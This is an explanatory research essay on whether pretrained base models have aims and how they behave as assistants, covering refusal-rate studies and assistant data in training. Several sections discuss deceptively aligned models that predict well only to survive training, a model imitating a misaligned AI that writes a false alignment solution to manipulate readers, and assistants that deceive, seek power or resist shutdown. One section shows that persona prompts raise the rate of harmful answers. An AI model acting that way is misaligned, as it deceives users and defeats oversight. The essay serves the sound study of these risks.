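Marks and colleagues also describe a test that compares an assistant with its own base model on something like a preference. In one prompt, a user asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, the sort of task that earlier tests at Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred tasks. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result of the flip, so the next word isn't the Assistant's.

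Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues then paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and ran each pair twice, once with the liked task on heads and once with it on tails, for a total of 50 prompts. Considering only the probabilities of heads and tails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially more probability to the result that would lead to the liked task, while its base model typically gave each result about 50%.

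Both models got the same prompts, and each pair was run again with heads and tails swapped, so a general habit of writing "heads" wouldn't look like a preference. The tuned model's lean therefore almost certainly came from post-training. However, this doesn't show that the model is a shoggoth. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, but the Assistant's traits might also leak into other voices, or the model might have learned to write scenes in which things go the Assistant's way.

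The base model's result near 50% is weaker evidence than it looks that the model has no aims of its own. The test used tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked and disliked, so it could only detect whether the base model shared those preferences, and there was little reason to expect that before post-training. A base model that preferred, for example, text that is easy to predict might also have stayed near 50%, as might an agent that wanted only to predict accurately, since 50% is the right prediction for a fair coin. A result far from 50% would also have been hard to interpret, because coins in fiction often land on whichever side makes the better story.

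Anthropic also ran the test itself, on one pair of models, and the 50 prompts recombine only ten tasks. It hasn't released the base weights, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same pair, though they could try it on base and tuned versions of Llama. The result counts against the idea that Claude's preferences were already present in the base model and would show up in whatever it wrote, but it doesn't settle whether the base model has other aims.

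### Could a predictor acquire aims in training?

Hubinger and colleagues accept much of the simulator view but don't assume that a language model is just a predictor. They list what a capable model might be internally. It could be a loose collection of rules of thumb, or a model of the world that produces predictions. It could also be an agent that wants to predict accurately over the long run and would accept some bad predictions now to make later ones easier. More worryingly, it could be an agent that wants something else entirely and predicts well only because good predictions let it survive training. Such an agent, which they call deceptively aligned, would look just like an honest predictor on the training text, so a low prediction loss can't rule it out.

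They nevertheless think that pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. A model needs detailed knowledge of the world to predict text, and once it has that knowledge, the goal of predicting the next token takes very little extra to specify. Satisfying human preferences takes much more to specify, because the goal has to include what counts as a preference. With a goal that complicated, training might more easily produce an agent that has some simple goal of its own and works out what its developers want as it goes along, a shortcut that saves little when the goal is prediction.

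A deceptive agent would also need to know that it is in training and to care about what happens afterwards. Pretraining does little to encourage either. A model can use knowledge of its own situation to improve relatively few of its predictions, and training penalizes each prediction individually, regardless of any long-term result.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain how this reassurance could fail. People make long-term plans, so a model that predicts people well probably contains the machinery for planning. Further training, especially reinforcement learning, could turn that machinery into the model's own way of choosing what to do. The goal of prediction is also less simple than it sounds, because a model has to generalise from its training text to some idea of which text it should predict, such as whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. A goal such as gaining as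 much power as possible might be simpler to specify, since an agent with that goal could work out the right predictions from it.

These are arguments about what training tends to produce, and Hubinger and colleagues didn't measure the aims of any model. The arguments make it reasonable to doubt that an ordinary base model has aims of its own. They would be much less reassuring about a checkpoint that had been through some reinforcement learning but that its developer still labelled "base".

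### Does "simulator" describe the network or only its text?

The word "simulator" is itself open to objection, because it might fairly describe the text a base model produces but poorly describe how the network works. Predicting text can be a different job from producing it, and sometimes a harder one. Suppose a teacher writes a worksheet that includes the line 391 = 17 × 23. The teacher picked 17 and 23 and multiplied them, but a model that has seen only "391 =" has to find the factors, so repeating the teacher's steps won't help. A network that predicts text well may therefore contain many problem-solving methods that have little to do with simulating a writer.

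Defenders can reply that they need only the claim about the text. When software samples one token after another, the text develops like a simulated scene, with characters who pursue their aims, regardless of what computation produced each token. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model contains representations of its characters. The experiments Andreas describes suggest that some networks represent at least a few facts about the writer.

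If the simulator view is only about the text, as in that reply, it can't establish that the network has no aims, because an agent with aims could produce the same text. The stronger conclusion needs a further argument, such as Hubinger and colleagues' argument about which networks training is likely to produce. The simulator view is therefore better supported as a description of characters than as a denial that the model has aims.

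### An accurate predictor can still be dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a base model could be dangerous even if it is only a predictor, because it might accurately predict something dangerous. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been outstanding humans, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, as AI systems improve and write more of what is online, a prompt that calls for extraordinarily good work will make an AI author more probable.

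Suppose someone gives a very capable model the title of a paper that completely solves the alignment problem. Human researchers are unlikely to produce such a paper any time soon, so the model assigns more probability to other authors. One possible author is a misaligned AI that has written a false solution to manipulate its readers. The model could imitate this AI without sharing its aims or being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who does their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence, and whose advice it would be unwise to follow. The training text needn't contain any such AI, as long as the model can infer that one might exist.

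Hubinger and colleagues demonstrate the first step with a version of GPT-3.5. After the model had written an essay about the future of AI, it completed a line about the author with "an AI writer". When the same line came before the essay, the model completed it with the name Sophia. They acknowledge that the model may have been more likely to mention AI because OpenAI had already tuned it to follow instructions.

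One precaution is to prompt only for work that humans could plausibly have produced. But even a small risk adds up over many attempts. If each answer independently has a probability p of imitating a deceptive AI, the first such answer will come after about 1/p attempts on average, or a thousand if p is 0.1%.

A prediction can help cause what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues imagine investors who use a model to forecast share prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast of a 10% fall makes investors sell until the price has fallen by 10%, while a forecast of no change leaves the price where it is. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the model should give. A model that took its own influence into account would in effect be choosing what happens. If it chose whatever it could predict best, it would favour stable, predictable futures, and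 Hubinger and colleagues point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

It is unclear whether a base model would take into account its predictions' influence on the world. Its predictions never affected the training text, so training gave it no reason either to consider their effects or to ignore them. Asking it to predict a world in which nobody reads its predictions might remove their influence, but other systems could still be anticipating what it would have predicted. To avoid this, Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the model would have to predict a world with no powerful AI.

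Most of this concerns models much more capable than a small Llama running on a laptop, but a milder version doesn't require great capability. Shanahan and colleagues point out that science fiction often features AIs that attack humans to protect themselves, so a suitable prompt can get a model to play one.

### Is "aligned" a category mistake?

If a network of this kind couldn't have aims, calling a base model's aims misaligned would be a category mistake (applying a word to a kind of thing it can't describe, as in "Tuesday is heavy"). But networks can at least behave as if they have aims. One that has learned chess by reinforcement learning, for example, reliably works towards checkmate. Whether pretraining has also produced a network with aims is a question of fact, and for ordinary base models the answer is probably no. If so, it isn't a category mistake to call the model aligned or misaligned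 in this sense, but both claims are false because the model isn't trying to do anything.

Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" here to ask whether training has produced a real predictor or something else, such as an agent that pretends to be one. A base model could be perfectly aligned in that sense and still continue the car forum text with the crooked dealer's advice.

The word "aligned" applies to a persona much as it does to a character in a novel. The mechanic wants the buyer to know about the gearbox, and the dealer doesn't. But that judgement applies to one persona in one context, while the weights determine how likely each persona is to answer a given prompt.

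## How does a base model behave when it is prompted to act as an assistant?

Most people who use a language model want it to act as a helpful assistant, and a base model will do so if the prompt makes clear that an assistant speaks next. Experiments on how it behaves in that role mostly count how many harmful requests it refuses, because this is fairly easy to test. The results vary enormously, and much of the variation comes from the prompt.

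### Refusing without being taught to

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Research published a few months later, also in 2024, seems to contradict this, reporting that base models often refuse such requests.

The two tests used different prompts. In the first, the model got only the request, so it might have continued with more requests. In the second, the four researchers used a simple dialogue format that marks the request as the user's turn and the next turn as the assistant's. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and a chat version of each refused 90% of the same requests.

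The team counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals that are worded differently, and the team expected it to miss more of them in base models, whose wording is less predictable. It can also count replies that aren't refusals, since "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that" may not be an objection to the request.

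The 48% is also an average over three prompt formats. The Qwen base model worked with the chat template of its tuned version, but the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the template of its tuned version, so the team modified that template. Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, normally gets an opening description of a helpful assistant. The team left this out for the base model so that the model wouldn't pick up the right behaviour from the prompt.

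Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read like a chatbot's, possibly because chatbot text had leaked into their pretraining data. But LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna explained its moral objections at length.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) later tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of the base models for which Meta's model card gives no clear safety results. With a plain dialogue format, the base model refused 21% of 100 harmful requests. Meta's tuned version refused 98%, and a version with only instruction tuning refused 99%. The base model refused just 1% of harmless requests, so something about the harmful requests made a refusal more likely.

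Some tuned models also fail to refuse reliably. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. It may therefore refuse less often than LLaMA 1 did with no safety training, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests.

All of these base models are small, and the newest is from 2024. The base versions of current models could well refuse more often, particularly if they were trained on more text written by or about AI assistants.

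### The same weights at 13% and at 100%

One of the four researchers later ran the same kind of test on Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text. When the prompt contained only labels for the user and the assistant, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. The researcher then added Vicuna's usual opening description, in which a curious user chats with an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". With that description, Pythia refused every harmful request.

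The added description doesn't mention safety or refusing, and the word "helpful" might even suggest that the assistant should comply. But the description makes it more likely that the next speaker is a courteous assistant, and such speakers probably often decline requests in Pythia's training text. In the sum over possible writers, the description changes P(h|x), the probability of each writer, but doesn't specify what any of them would do.

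Many of Pythia's refusals were claims of inability, in which the assistant said that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. Sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common online, and people often write them when they don't know the answer. A refusal of this kind is weak evidence of good conduct, because someone who says they can't help with a harmful request might help if they knew how. A scoring rule based on opening phrases can count these claims of inability together with refusals by someone unwilling to do harm. The phrases that Du and colleagues count include "I don't", which would also match "I don't know".

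The refusal rate is thus a property of the weights and the prompt together. For n requests q₁ to qₙ and a surrounding prompt C, the expected rate is

r(C) = (1/n) Σᵢ P(refusal | C, qᵢ)

Changing the prompt C by a couple of sentences raised Pythia's measured refusal rate from 13% to 100%. A model card could truthfully report either number as "the refusal rate" of Pythia's base weights, but a reader who saw only one would badly misjudge how the model behaves under the other prompt.

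The way software picks tokens can exaggerate such swings. The original test on three models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Suppose, for illustration, that for every request a model gives a 45% probability to an opening that leads to a refusal and 55% to one that leads to an answer. Greedy decoding then produces no refusals. If an extra sentence in the prompt swaps the two probabilities, greedy decoding produces only refusals, while sampling at random from the model's distribution would raise the refusal rate only from 45% to 55%. If the Pythia test also used greedy decoding, the underlying probabilities may have moved less than the reported figures suggest.

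Pythia's 13% refusal rate in the plain format probably can't be treated as its real rate, because no format is neutral.

The label "Assistant" affects which kind of character a base model predicts, and the model would probably predict a much less scrupulous speaker if the label were "Henchman". With no label at all, base models seem not to refuse requests. The plain format is itself a prompt, so a tester can use it to compare two base models only if they keep it the same for both.

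### How much of a chat model can a prompt reproduce?

If one short description can make a model that rarely refuses always refuse, prompts might also reproduce much of a chat model's other behaviour. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares base and tuned models token by token and finds that, at most positions in a text, both rank the same token as most likely to come next. For example, once an answer about the moon landing is under way, both will tend to continue it with the same facts.

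However, two models can agree at most positions and still behave very differently. A single choice may determine whether a reply begins "I cannot" or "First, you", and both models would then continue a given opening in much the same way. The few positions where the models disagree could be the ones that matter for safety.

The same paper introduces URIAL, a fixed prompt that makes a base model answer like an assistant. It works much like the fourteen invented conversations that Askell and colleagues used, but contains only some instructions and three example answers. The prompt closes much of the gap between base models and their tuned versions.

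Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, measured that gap for Llama 2 7B on two sets of questions. One had 434 short, contested questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and the other had 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. GPT-4 rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Contested questions | Open-ended questions |
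|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, plain question-and-answer format | 2.21 | 3.08 |
| Llama 2 base, URIAL prompt | 4.00 | 4.34 |
| Llama 2 Chat, plain format | 4.78 | 4.94 |

The base model's answers also varied more than the chat model's. Lake and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers to the same question as the number of word stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. On the contested questions, average similarity was 0.17 for the base model in the plain format and 0.36 for the chat model. The base model usually took one side, while the chat model tended to present both. This is roughly what one would expect if the base model's answers come from many writers and the chat model's mostly come from one.

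Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers. Their most successful prompts included the chat model's answers to similar questions and a summary of its answer to the current question. On the open-ended questions, the base model's answers overlapped with the chat model's by 0.33, almost as much as two of the chat model's answers overlapped with each other (0.34). On the contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning brings out useful behaviour that the base model already had, without extending it.

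The comparison favors the base model because Lake and colleagues took the most similar of its five answers but averaged over the chat model's answers. The summaries also outlined what the base model should write. The result is good evidence that a base model can write a chat model's answers, at least for small models and everyday questions in English, but much weaker evidence about what the base model would write without such an outline.

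That difference matters more for conduct than for ability. Lake and colleagues reason that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, the model has it. By the same reasoning, a base model has the capacity both to help a poisoner and to refuse, since different prompts can bring out either.

The URIAL prompt shows how easily a tester can put the behaviour being tested into the prompt. In one of its three examples, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone. The instructions also forbid harmful content. If a base model with this prompt refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it is following an example in its prompt. Pythia's refusals are more interesting because its prompt contained no example of refusing and no instruction to refuse.

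### Does tuning reuse the base model's refusals?

Researchers have examined models' internal states to learn whether post-training strengthens something already in the base model or builds something new, which counting refusals can't show. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers that it computes at each token, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be strongly or weakly present. In chat models, researchers have found a direction that is strongly present when the model reads a harmful request. Strengthening it artificially makthe model refuse harmless requests too.

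*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that this pattern also appears in base models when they read harmful requests, even with a bare prompt that doesn't lead them to refuse. Safety training may therefore teach the model to refuse based on a distinction the base model already makes.

The four researchers who reported the 48% figure also tested whether the direction affects what base models write. In Qwen and Gemma, the same direction controlled refusals before and after tuning: strengthening it made the base models refuse more, and suppressing it almost eliminated their refusals. In LLaMA 1, strengthening the direction also increased refusals, but suppressing it didn't stop the base model from refusing, and a direction taken from the base model itself often made the model claim it was unable to help. Tuning seems to have changed more than how often LLaMA 1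 refuses.

Du and colleagues tested the transfer in reverse, strengthening each base model's refusal direction in its tuned version. The tuned Llama 3.1 refused 8% of harmless requests when the base model's direction was strengthened and 100% when its own was. The figures were 9% and 75% for Gemma 2 9B, and 27% and 68% for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

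The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A base model may respond to the direction that tuning has sharpened, while the base model's own direction is too rough to control the tuned model. The evidence for Qwen is also mixed, because in another test by Du and colleagues, the base model's direction affected the tuned model nearly as much as the tuned model's own direction did.

More recent work suggests that the idea of a single refusal direction is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of requests that chat models should decline or treat with caution, including harmful requests, impossible ones and ones with missing information. The directions for these sets often differed substantially, and refusals on safety grounds grouped separately from admissions that a request was beyond the model's abilities.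 Yet strengthening any of the directions made the models refuse in general, and worsened their handling of harmless requests to a similar degree.

Joad and colleagues studied only tuned models, but their result affects how to read the tests on base models. If strengthening many different directions can produce refusals, then making a base model refuse with a chat model's direction doesn't show that the two models share a mechanism. The suppression tests are more informative, and they support a shared mechanism in Qwen and Gemma but not in LLaMA 1. Whether Pythia's claims of inability have their own direction is also worth checking.

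### The helpful character before tuning

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character as a whole, of which refusing is only one habit. They had three chat models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and jester. They recorded the average internal state for each role and for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the average state of the ordinary assistant minus the average over the roles that the model fully played. In all three models, it lay close to the main dimension along which the roles differed, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other.

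Lu and colleagues tested whether any of this exists before post-training, using the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They took the axis from the tuned versions and strengthened it in the base models. Base models don't reliably take turns in a conversation, so the prompts were openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 continuations of each opening at each strength.

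As Lu and colleagues strengthened the axis, speakers in the continuations more often had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. They less often had a spiritual or religious purpose. Lu and colleagues suggest that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

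Lu and colleagues also compared the map of roles in Gemma's base and tuned models. The three main dimensions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 (1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one). But they made the base model's map by having it read answers written by the tuned model, so the result shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it reads them, not that it would play them in the same way.

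Anthropic's researchers say in their summary of the work that the axis was extracted from both the base and the tuned models. But the steering experiments on base models used the tuned models' axis, so they show its effect in a base model without showing that the base model has an equally clear axis of its own. Pushing a base model towards therapists and consultants might make it refuse harmful requests more often, but the experiments didn't include any.

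### Is a refusal only a likely continuation?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that a base model's refusals have anything to do with alignment. On the simulator view, the model refuses only because a refusal is a likely continuation of the prompt. The 21% for Llama 3.1 would then be evidence of how assistants behave in the training text, but not of whether the model objects to anything.

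The sceptic is right that a base model's refusals aren't evidence of aims. But a chat model also produces its refusals one probable token at a time, and post-training has made them much more probable in the assistant's turns. If we discount the base model's refusals because they are likely continuations, we should discount the chat model's too.

Chat models' refusals also depend on which persona the model is playing. Lu and colleagues tested three chat models, which gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of harmful questions asked on their own. When the prompt first assigned a persona likely to comply, the figure rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. As the characters would suggest, a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

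The difference in conduct between base and tuned models seems to be one of degree, though it is large. With ordinary prompts, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 refuses nearly all harmful requests, while the base version refuses about a fifth. That gap matters for safety even if both models refuse by predicting text.

Chat models and base models could still differ in kind inside the network. Du and colleagues' results suggest that post-training at least partly changes how models refuse, and in the coin-flip test Claude leaned towards outcomes that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model didn't. These results make it unsafe to assume that a chat model's refusals are just the base model's refusals made more frequent, though neither shows that a chat model refuses because it cares about the consequences.

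Refusal tests miss much of what people worry about in an AI assistant. A model could refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still deceive its user, seek power or resist being shut down. Testing for these behaviors requires situations in which the assistant itself has a decision to make, like those Tice and colleagues used to measure misalignment rates in specially pretrained models.

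## How much assistant material have "base" checkpoints already seen?

When the base versions of Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful requests in phrases that sound like ChatGPT, they may be copying ChatGPT. Even without post-training, a model can be trained on plenty of text written by AI assistants. Some of it comes from the web, where chatbot output has spread since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers also use earlier chat models to write training text, and some deliberately add instruction data, which is normally used in post-training.

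### Chatbot text on the web

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Ettinger and colleagues took 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens from Common Crawl pages collected up to the end of 2024.

Hugging Face, which built the pretraining dataset *FineWeb*, looked for signs of chatbot text in successive web crawls by counting phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "certainly!". Their frequency stayed about the same until the crawl of spring 2023 and then rose steeply. People write "delve" too, so the count indicates a trend but not how much of the text came from a chatbot.

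*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. The researchers ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from crawls between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022. The reported growth rates imply a share of roughly 11% at the start of 2025, just after Olmo 3's web data ends.

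Few of these pages are likely to show a chatbot responding to a user. A web page that ChatGPT writes for a roofing contractor will have ChatGPT's style, but it won't contain a user, an assistant or a refusal. A base model probably learns more about the Assistant from transcripts and from articles that quote chatbots.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched several training corpora for the phrase "as an AI language model". It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the older public collection used to train Pythia. In Dolma v1.7, a newer collection from Ai2, it occurs 742 times in 2.6 trillion tokens, or 0.28 times per billion. OLMo 2's instruction-tuning data has about 2,664 occurrences per billion, more than 9,000 times the density in Dolma. One phrase is a narrow measure, but a better one probably wouldn't close a gap this large.

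Chatbot text on the web can't explain every refusal by a base model, since LLaMA 1 learned to refuse from text written before ChatGPT's release.

### Text written by earlier chat models

Alibaba's 2024 technical report on Qwen2 says the company used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data. According to Hugging Face, Microsoft described the training data for its Phi-3 models as heavily filtered web pages plus text generated by language models.

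Ai2 gives much more detail about Olmo 3. For midtraining, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, a Qwen2.5 chat model wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic add up to about 58% of the midtraining mix.

Much of this text would teach a base model how chat models explain things, but little about conduct. A multiple-choice question about photosynthesis, for example, involves no decision about whether to help. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers, are closer to an assistant's behaviour. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has traces from Google's Gemini and several other models. If any of those traces include reasoning about whether to answer, Olmo 3 has had some training in predicting such reasoning.

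Chat data can also influence which human-written text gets into the corpus. Ai2 trained a classifier to score the quality of web pages, and its examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. The examples of poor text came from ordinary web pages. Ai2 then favoured high-scoring pages, repeating some up to seven times. A page that resembled a helpful chatbot's answer was therefore more likely to be selected, even if a person wrote it in 2009. Searching the corpus for chatbot phrases would not detect this effect.

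### Instruction data added on purpose

The Qwen2 report also says that Alibaba added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining, to make the model better at following instructions, and that it had done something similar with previous Qwen models. That presumably includes Qwen 1.5, which would help explain why its base model behaved so much like a chat model.

Ai2 keeps chats and question-and-answer pairs out of Olmo 3's pretraining, partly because they raise benchmark scores so much that they could hide the effects of other data. It adds them in midtraining. The shares below are totals of the individual sources Ettinger and colleagues list.

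| Type of text | Share of Olmo 3's midtraining mix | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4% | High-quality pages, some chosen for science and technology |
| Code | 20.0% | Public code, half of it rewritten Python |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | Synthetic problems, solutions and rewritten web pages |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Questions based on Reddit, Wikipedia and other web text |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | Worked reasoning, much of it from other companies' models |
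| Instruction data | 6.1% | Flan (5.0%) and Tülu 3 (1.1%) |
| Academic documents | 5.0% | Text extracted from PDFs |

Flan consists mostly of older language-processing tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging whether a review is favourable, rewritten as instructions. Training on it teaches a model to follow instructions, but it has little to do with chatbots. Ai2 built Tülu 3 for instruction tuning, so Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on about 1.1 billion tokens of post-training data. Ai2 removed the chat template markers and put a blank line between the turns.

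If this version of Tülu 3 contains "as an AI language model" as often as the one Šekrst searched, the phrase appeared about 2,900 times in Olmo 3's midtraining, four times its count in all of Dolma v1.7.

Ai2 says it includes instruction data to prepare the base model for post-training. It also instruction-tuned trial versions of the base model to test each candidate data mix, so its choice of base model depended partly on how good an assistant the model would make. Instruction data is only about 0.1% of the text in Olmo 3's base training, but Ai2 adds it near the end, along with other data it hopes will improve particular skills.

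Developers who reuse another lab's data mix can also inherit the assistant material in it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model midtrained on Ai2's Olmo 3 mix, with a few changes to the science and reasoning data, so the base model inherited Ai2's instruction data. For many other models, such as Mistral Large 3, outsiders can't check whether the base model saw such material.

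### Text that developers take out

Google's 2024 technical report on Gemma 2 says the company filtered the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", hoping to make both the base and tuned models less likely to produce harmful content.

Removing text from a corpus could raise a base model's refusal rate without adding any refusals. Suppose a corpus contains 100 replies to dangerous requests, of which 80 help and 20 refuse. If a filter removes 60 of the helpful replies, refusals rise from 20% of the replies to 50%. But a filter may well discard a whole page because of the request on it, which would remove any refusal on that page too. Without a version of Gemma 2 trained on the unfiltered data, it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

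### What a series of checkpoints can show

Intermediate checkpoints can help show which of these sources a behaviour came from. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) announced thousands of them for OLMo 2. Ai2 (2026) announced the newer Olmo Hybrid in March, and the checkpoint names listed in Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* show whether each checkpoint comes from pretraining, midtraining or the long-context stage. If a behaviour grew slowly during pretraining, web text would be a likely source. A sudden rise in midtraining would point to something in the midtraining mix.

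Šekrst did this for how models describe themselves, using 34 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 32 of an OLMo 2 model with about a billion. Eight of the OLMo 2 checkpoints came from midtraining. Šekrst asked each checkpoint ten questions, such as "Are you conscious?", in five forms. One form was a plain question and answer, and another was a story in which somebody asks a chatbot the question. Šekrst generated 25 continuations of every prompt, 1,250 per checkpoint, and counted those in which the speaker claimed to be an AI.

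Pythia produced 62 such continuations out of 42,500, and a manual check found that all of them were accidents. OLMo 2's checkpoint at one billion training tokens produced none. The model had started producing them by 147 billion tokens, and the number then stayed between 6 and 45 per checkpoint without growing further. About three quarters of these claims came from the story prompts. In the plain question-and-answer form, the speaker claimed to be an AI only 0.8% of the time.

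Instruction tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens raised the share of continuations in which the speaker claimed to be an AI from 1.8% at the end of pretraining to 31.1%. Much of the increase depended on the chat template, since the share was only 7.1% when Šekrst gave the tuned model the same prompts as plain text.

Šekrst expected chatbot text from the web to make the base model talk like a chatbot, but reports that it did not. The base model learned to write a chatbot as a character in a story, and instruction tuning was needed to make that character the usual speaker.

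This is good evidence about two small models, but it is less clear how far it applies to a large base model from 2026, which was probably trained on more chatbot text. The plain question-and-answer prompts also never mention an AI assistant, so they can't show how a model would respond to one that does.

OLMo 2's midtraining checkpoints behaved much like those from the end of pretraining, even though *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the midtraining mix. Evidently, a model can train on instruction data without adopting an AI persona. Repeating the test on Olmo 3 would be more informative, because its mix includes Tülu 3 conversations, in which one of the speakers is an AI assistant.

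Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked inside 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model for four character traits: evil, sycophantic (always agreeing with the user), impolite and humorous. At each checkpoint, they had the model write about characters with each trait and characters with its opposite, and used its internal activations to derive a direction for that trait. They then strengthened that direction while the model wrote about something else.

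The first usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from these early checkpoints also brought out the same traits in the finished chat model. Results were broadly similar for Apertus, which was trained on different data.

A base model can therefore represent an evil or sycophantic character long before Ai2 adds any instruction data, so finding such a character in a base model isn't evidence that its developer trained it on assistant material. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't trace the Assistant character, which may well form later than a simple trait like malice.

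Neither study followed refusals through base training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares an OLMo model only at the end of each training stage. It reports that the base model rarely refused, while every model from instruction tuning onwards refused nearly all of the selected prompts.

Tracking refusals across checkpoints would be fairly simple. A tester would give every checkpoint the same harmful and harmless requests, once with plain speaker labels and once with a sentence introducing an AI assistant, and sample several replies to each. The tester would have to score unwillingness separately from claims of inability, because a weak early checkpoint may often claim to be unable to help. The checkpoints should be closely spaced around the start of midtraining, when developers often add instruction data.

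Developers usually also lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, at about the same point. Ettinger and colleagues warn that the learning rate strongly affects how good a model looks partway through training, so a jump in refusals could come from the new data or from the smaller adjustments. Ai2 already separates these effects when it tests how a dataset affects capabilities. It trains one copy of the model on five billion tokens of the dataset and five billion of web text, and another on ten billion tokens of web text alone. Counting refusals in both copies would show what the dataset contributed.

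### Base models sold as free of instruction data

At least one company now advertises a checkpoint as free of instruction data. Arcee AI published three versions of its 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large. One of them, TrueBase, is a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into pretraining, before the learning rate was lowered and "without any instruct data". On the download page, Arcee AI adds that TrueBase has no "pre-baked alignment".

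The company also offers the completed base model, which Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* describes as a checkpoint after 17 trillion tokens that has been through the later stages of base training but not instruction tuning. TrueBase hasn't been instruction-tuned either, but it is the only one of the two that Arcee promises has seen no instruction data. According to VentureBeat, developers typically add such data in the second and third phases of pretraining, which TrueBase skips. This strongly suggests that the completed base model has seen some, though Arcee doesn't say so outright.

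TrueBase is useful because it lets researchers study a very large model from before that point. But Arcee's promise covers only instruction data and doesn't rule out chatbot text from the web or text that an earlier chat model wrote. A model that skips the last stages may also have already seen the kind of material they contain. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, the card for a similar checkpoint of a smaller model, notes that the model missed the final mix, which was high in mathematics and code, but had already trained on a lot of both.

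"Without pre-baked alignment" is fair if it means that Arcee did no alignment training. But that doesn't mean TrueBase has no tendencies of its own when someone prompts it as an assistant, and its alignment prior could be good or bad.

### A clear line for the procedure, a matter of degree for the data

"Without instruction tuning" clearly distinguishes models by training procedure. It means the developer didn't run a separate stage of training on requests and responses, which is true of both Olmo 3's base model and Pythia.

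The phrase "base model" is a poor guide to the training data, which differs by degree. Instruction tuning usually has the same basic objective as pretraining. The Tülu 3 conversations train the model in much the same way in midtraining as in instruction tuning, except that they make up about one token in ninety and lack the chat template. The low proportion is a real difference, since Šekrst's results suggest that concentration matters a great deal. But there's no obvious percentage of conversation data at which a model stops being a base model.

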